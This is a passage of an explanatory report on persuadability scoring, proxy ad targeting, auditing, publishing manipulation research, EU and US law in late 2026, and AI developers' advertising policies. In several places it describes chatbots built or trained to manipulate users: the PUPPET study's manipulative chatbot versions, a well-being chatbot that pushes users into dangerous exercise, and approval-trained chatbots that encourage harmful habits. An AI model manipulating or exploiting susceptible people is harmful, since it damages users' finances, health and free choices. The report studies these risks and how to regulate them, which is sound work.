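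If the company does need a score, the most useful data are people's responses to earlier safeguards that it assigned at random. Personality traits inferred from private messages are more intrusive and have predicted little. Deleting sensitive fields is a sensible precaution but won't keep sensitive traits out of the score. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examined Facebook after it had stopped letting advertisers target people by ethnicity or political affiliation. It found that in the five weeks before the 2022 American midterm elections, political advertisers still spent millions of dollars on ads that included or excluded people by interests that divided strongly along party or racial lines.

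Even a mistaken inference can work as a proxy for race. Facebook's category for the film *The Breakfast Club* mostly picked out Black users, probably because Facebook confused the film with a radio show of the same name. A company therefore has to measure who ends up on its list, because the names of the inputs may not reveal it.

The company should delete a score when it no longer predicts how a user will respond, which the company can check with a small random control group. A score based on someone's mood may be accurate for only hours, while one based on their response to repeated warnings might be accurate for a year. Auditors need some records after the scores are deleted, but group totals and a small sealed sample will often be enough.

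The bank then has to decide who can query the score. The payment system uses a customer's score to determine whether to delay a payment, and nobody in the bank needs a list of its thousand most gullible customers. The bank can allow lookups of one customer at a time, only when that customer makes a payment, and provide no way to sort customers by score. Staff could still rebuild the list through thousands of lookups, so the bank also has to limit and log them.

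Keeping the scores away from advertising and engagement teams is difficult. If a gambling company stops sending offers to people at risk by giving its marketing system a list of whom to exclude, that list identifies vulnerable customers. A separate system could instead remove those people after the marketing team has chosen its recipients, without revealing who they were. But systems that optimise for clicks or approval can still learn who is susceptible without seeing the scores.

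Outside auditors therefore need to see results as well as policies. They should be able to check how many of the flagged people were really at risk, whether the safeguard helped them, and whether they later received more sales messages than similar people without a flag. Some audits need no cooperation from the company. Sapiezynski and colleagues used public data and Facebook's advertiser tools to measure how strongly each targeting interest divided users by race or party, without buying an advert. But to find out which advertisers used those interests, they relied on Facebook's public advert library, which gives targeting details only for political adverts.

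### What to publish

| What is public | What outsiders can check | What an exploiter gains |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about groups | Whether the pattern fits other evidence | Usually little, unless the group is easy to find and contact |
| Code without data | Whether the analysis matches its description | A method that is probably public already |
| Data about individuals | Whether the results hold up | Material for building a model, and perhaps participants' identities |
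| A working model | How well it ranks new people | A ready-made way to rank targets |

Shen and colleagues put their PUPPET dataset online and published the instructions they gave to all six versions of the chatbot, including the manipulative ones. The consent form told participants that de-identified data would become a shared resource for researchers and that they could ask to withdraw. Participants agreed before they knew that the chatbot might have a hidden aim. The researchers explained this afterwards, so people could still withdraw, but the researchers cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

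The instructions probably give a manipulator little help, since anyone can tell a chatbot to flatter people or exaggerate a product's popularity. Publishing such material has also had a clear benefit, because Smith and colleagues adapted one of the manipulative chatbots to test their warning labels. The conversations are more useful for auditing a chatbot than for choosing victims.

The participants' profiles are a harder case because the details in them, taken together, could identify some people even without a name. The researchers recorded age, nationality, occupation, hobbies, income, relationship status, personality and moral values. The profiles barely improved the predictions, so most other researchers would lose little if they got only the conversations and belief ratings. Those who wanted to check the finding about profiles could apply for the full data if they agreed not to identify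 anyone.

A bank has much less reason to publish its own model. It could report that its warnings work well for self-employed customers and let an auditor test the model on the bank's premises.

### The law in late 2026

| Law | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, exploiting vulnerabilities | AI systems that exploit age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and are likely to cause significant harm | Banned since February 2025, with wider enforcement since August 2026 |
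| EU AI Act, manipulation | AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and are likely to cause significant harm | The same |
| EU Digital Services Act | Adverts on online platforms based on profiling with sensitive data, or on any profiling of users known to be minors | In force |
| EU political advertising regulation | Targeting political adverts online with personal data | In full effect since October 2025 |
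| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The use of data about identifiable people, including inferences | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | In force |

The AI Act's bans restrict how a company uses an estimate of persuadability, but they don't stop it from making one. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a system distorts behaviour if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken, which is the same comparison that defines persuadability. Authorities don't have to measure this effect, because a likely effect is enough. They normally consider the average person in the targeted group, though they can consider individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised.

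The manipulation ban doesn't require proof of intent. In the guidelines' example, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them into dangerous exercise. Its provider can break the ban without meaning to if it failed to take suitable precautions. A company whose chatbot learned from users' approval to encourage harmful habits could be in the same position.

By contrast, the European Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises this as persuasion that is transparent, compatible with free and informed consent, and within other laws. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the guidelines are not legally binding. Courts may therefore read the AI Act differently.

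The EU's amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It delayed the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but not the bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement of the Act (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Companies that break a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the newest bans, which concern AI-generated sexual images and took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

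The Digital Services Act's limits on profiling apply to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, a separate category (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The limits therefore don't clearly cover adverts in ChatGPT.

From January 2027, OpenAI must also assess the risks of its advertising system, publish a searchable record of adverts and give approved researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They add that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. It is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary conversations, where most of the persuasion would take place.

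Sapiezynski and colleagues explain that EU law requires people's explicit consent before anyone uses their data to target political adverts. The law also prohibits using data that reveal traits such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, but it does not ban microtargeting. A campaign could still build an uplift model from other data about people who consented. However, few people might consent, and those who do might not respond like other voters.

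Data protection law covers the estimate itself, because a susceptibility score attached to an identifiable person is personal data even if a company inferred it. The company needs a legal basis for making the score, and must stop using someone's data for direct marketing if they object. Stricter rules apply to data about matters such as health and political opinions, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules also cover data that reveal such matters indirectly. The stricter rules would probably apply to a score that amounts to a diagnosis of gambling addiction, but probably not to a general score for gullibility.

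The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can apply when a decision has a "significant effect", which is broader than the AI Act's "significant harm". Profiling voters to target them with political messages could have such an effect without causing significant harm.

The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states want to keep the current definition of personal data. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

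American consumer protection law has no list of protected vulnerabilities. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness includes undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as people with cancer who are offered fake cures. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the commission judges whether the claim is deceptive from that group's point of view. This flexibility lets the law cover lonely or grieving people, but a company can't tell in advance exactly where the limits are.

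### AI developers' own policies

Developers have also set rules for themselves. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allowed general political persuasion but not persuasion that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. It said the adverts would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. It also promised not to show adverts to users it believed were under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. Anthropic said the following month that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no adverts.

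Even if OpenAI keeps conversations from advertisers, it can still use them to choose adverts. If its system favours the adverts each user is most likely to click on, it could concentrate bad ones on susceptible people, much as Meta's reportedly does. An auditor could test the promise that adverts don't affect answers by randomly switching adverts on and off and comparing what the chatbot recommends.

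Developers also differ in how they treat persuasion as a risk. Google tested Gemini 3 for harmful manipulation and published the results when it released the model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks tracked by its safety framework in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through other policies. In the EU, addressing this risk is no longer entirely voluntary. According to Xinhua, harmful manipulation is among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

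### People and harms the rules miss

The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover everyone who is easy to exploit. The European Commission says the ban can protect people who are temporarily unemployed or heavily in debt, but not people who are merely lonely, because anyone can be lonely. A 45-year-old who has just lost a partner and inherited a large sum would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason. The separate ban on manipulation might still protect them, but only if the seller used a manipulative or deceptive technique. An accurate, clearly labelled advert for a risky investment, timed for the week of the funeral, might break neither ban.

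An older EU law on unfair commercial practices comes closer to covering susceptibility itself. It protects identifiable groups who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or "credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee how a practice would affect them. But it applies only to commerce, so it would not cover a political campaign that looked for credulous voters.

Under the guidelines, the vulnerability ban also doesn't apply to targeting based on broad consumer details, such as the model of someone's phone, the size of their city or how often they travel. An uplift model could combine dozens of these details to rank people effectively by how persuadable they are, without using age, disability or poverty. The company might not know why the people at the top respond, and a regulator would struggle to show that the model exploits a listed vulnerability.

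Small losses are another gap, because the harm to each person has to be significant. A scheme that used AI to take £5 from each of a million susceptible people might not meet that threshold, although other laws against fraud or unfair selling could apply. Political persuasion is even harder to cover, since a changed vote is not a physical, psychological or financial injury to the voter.
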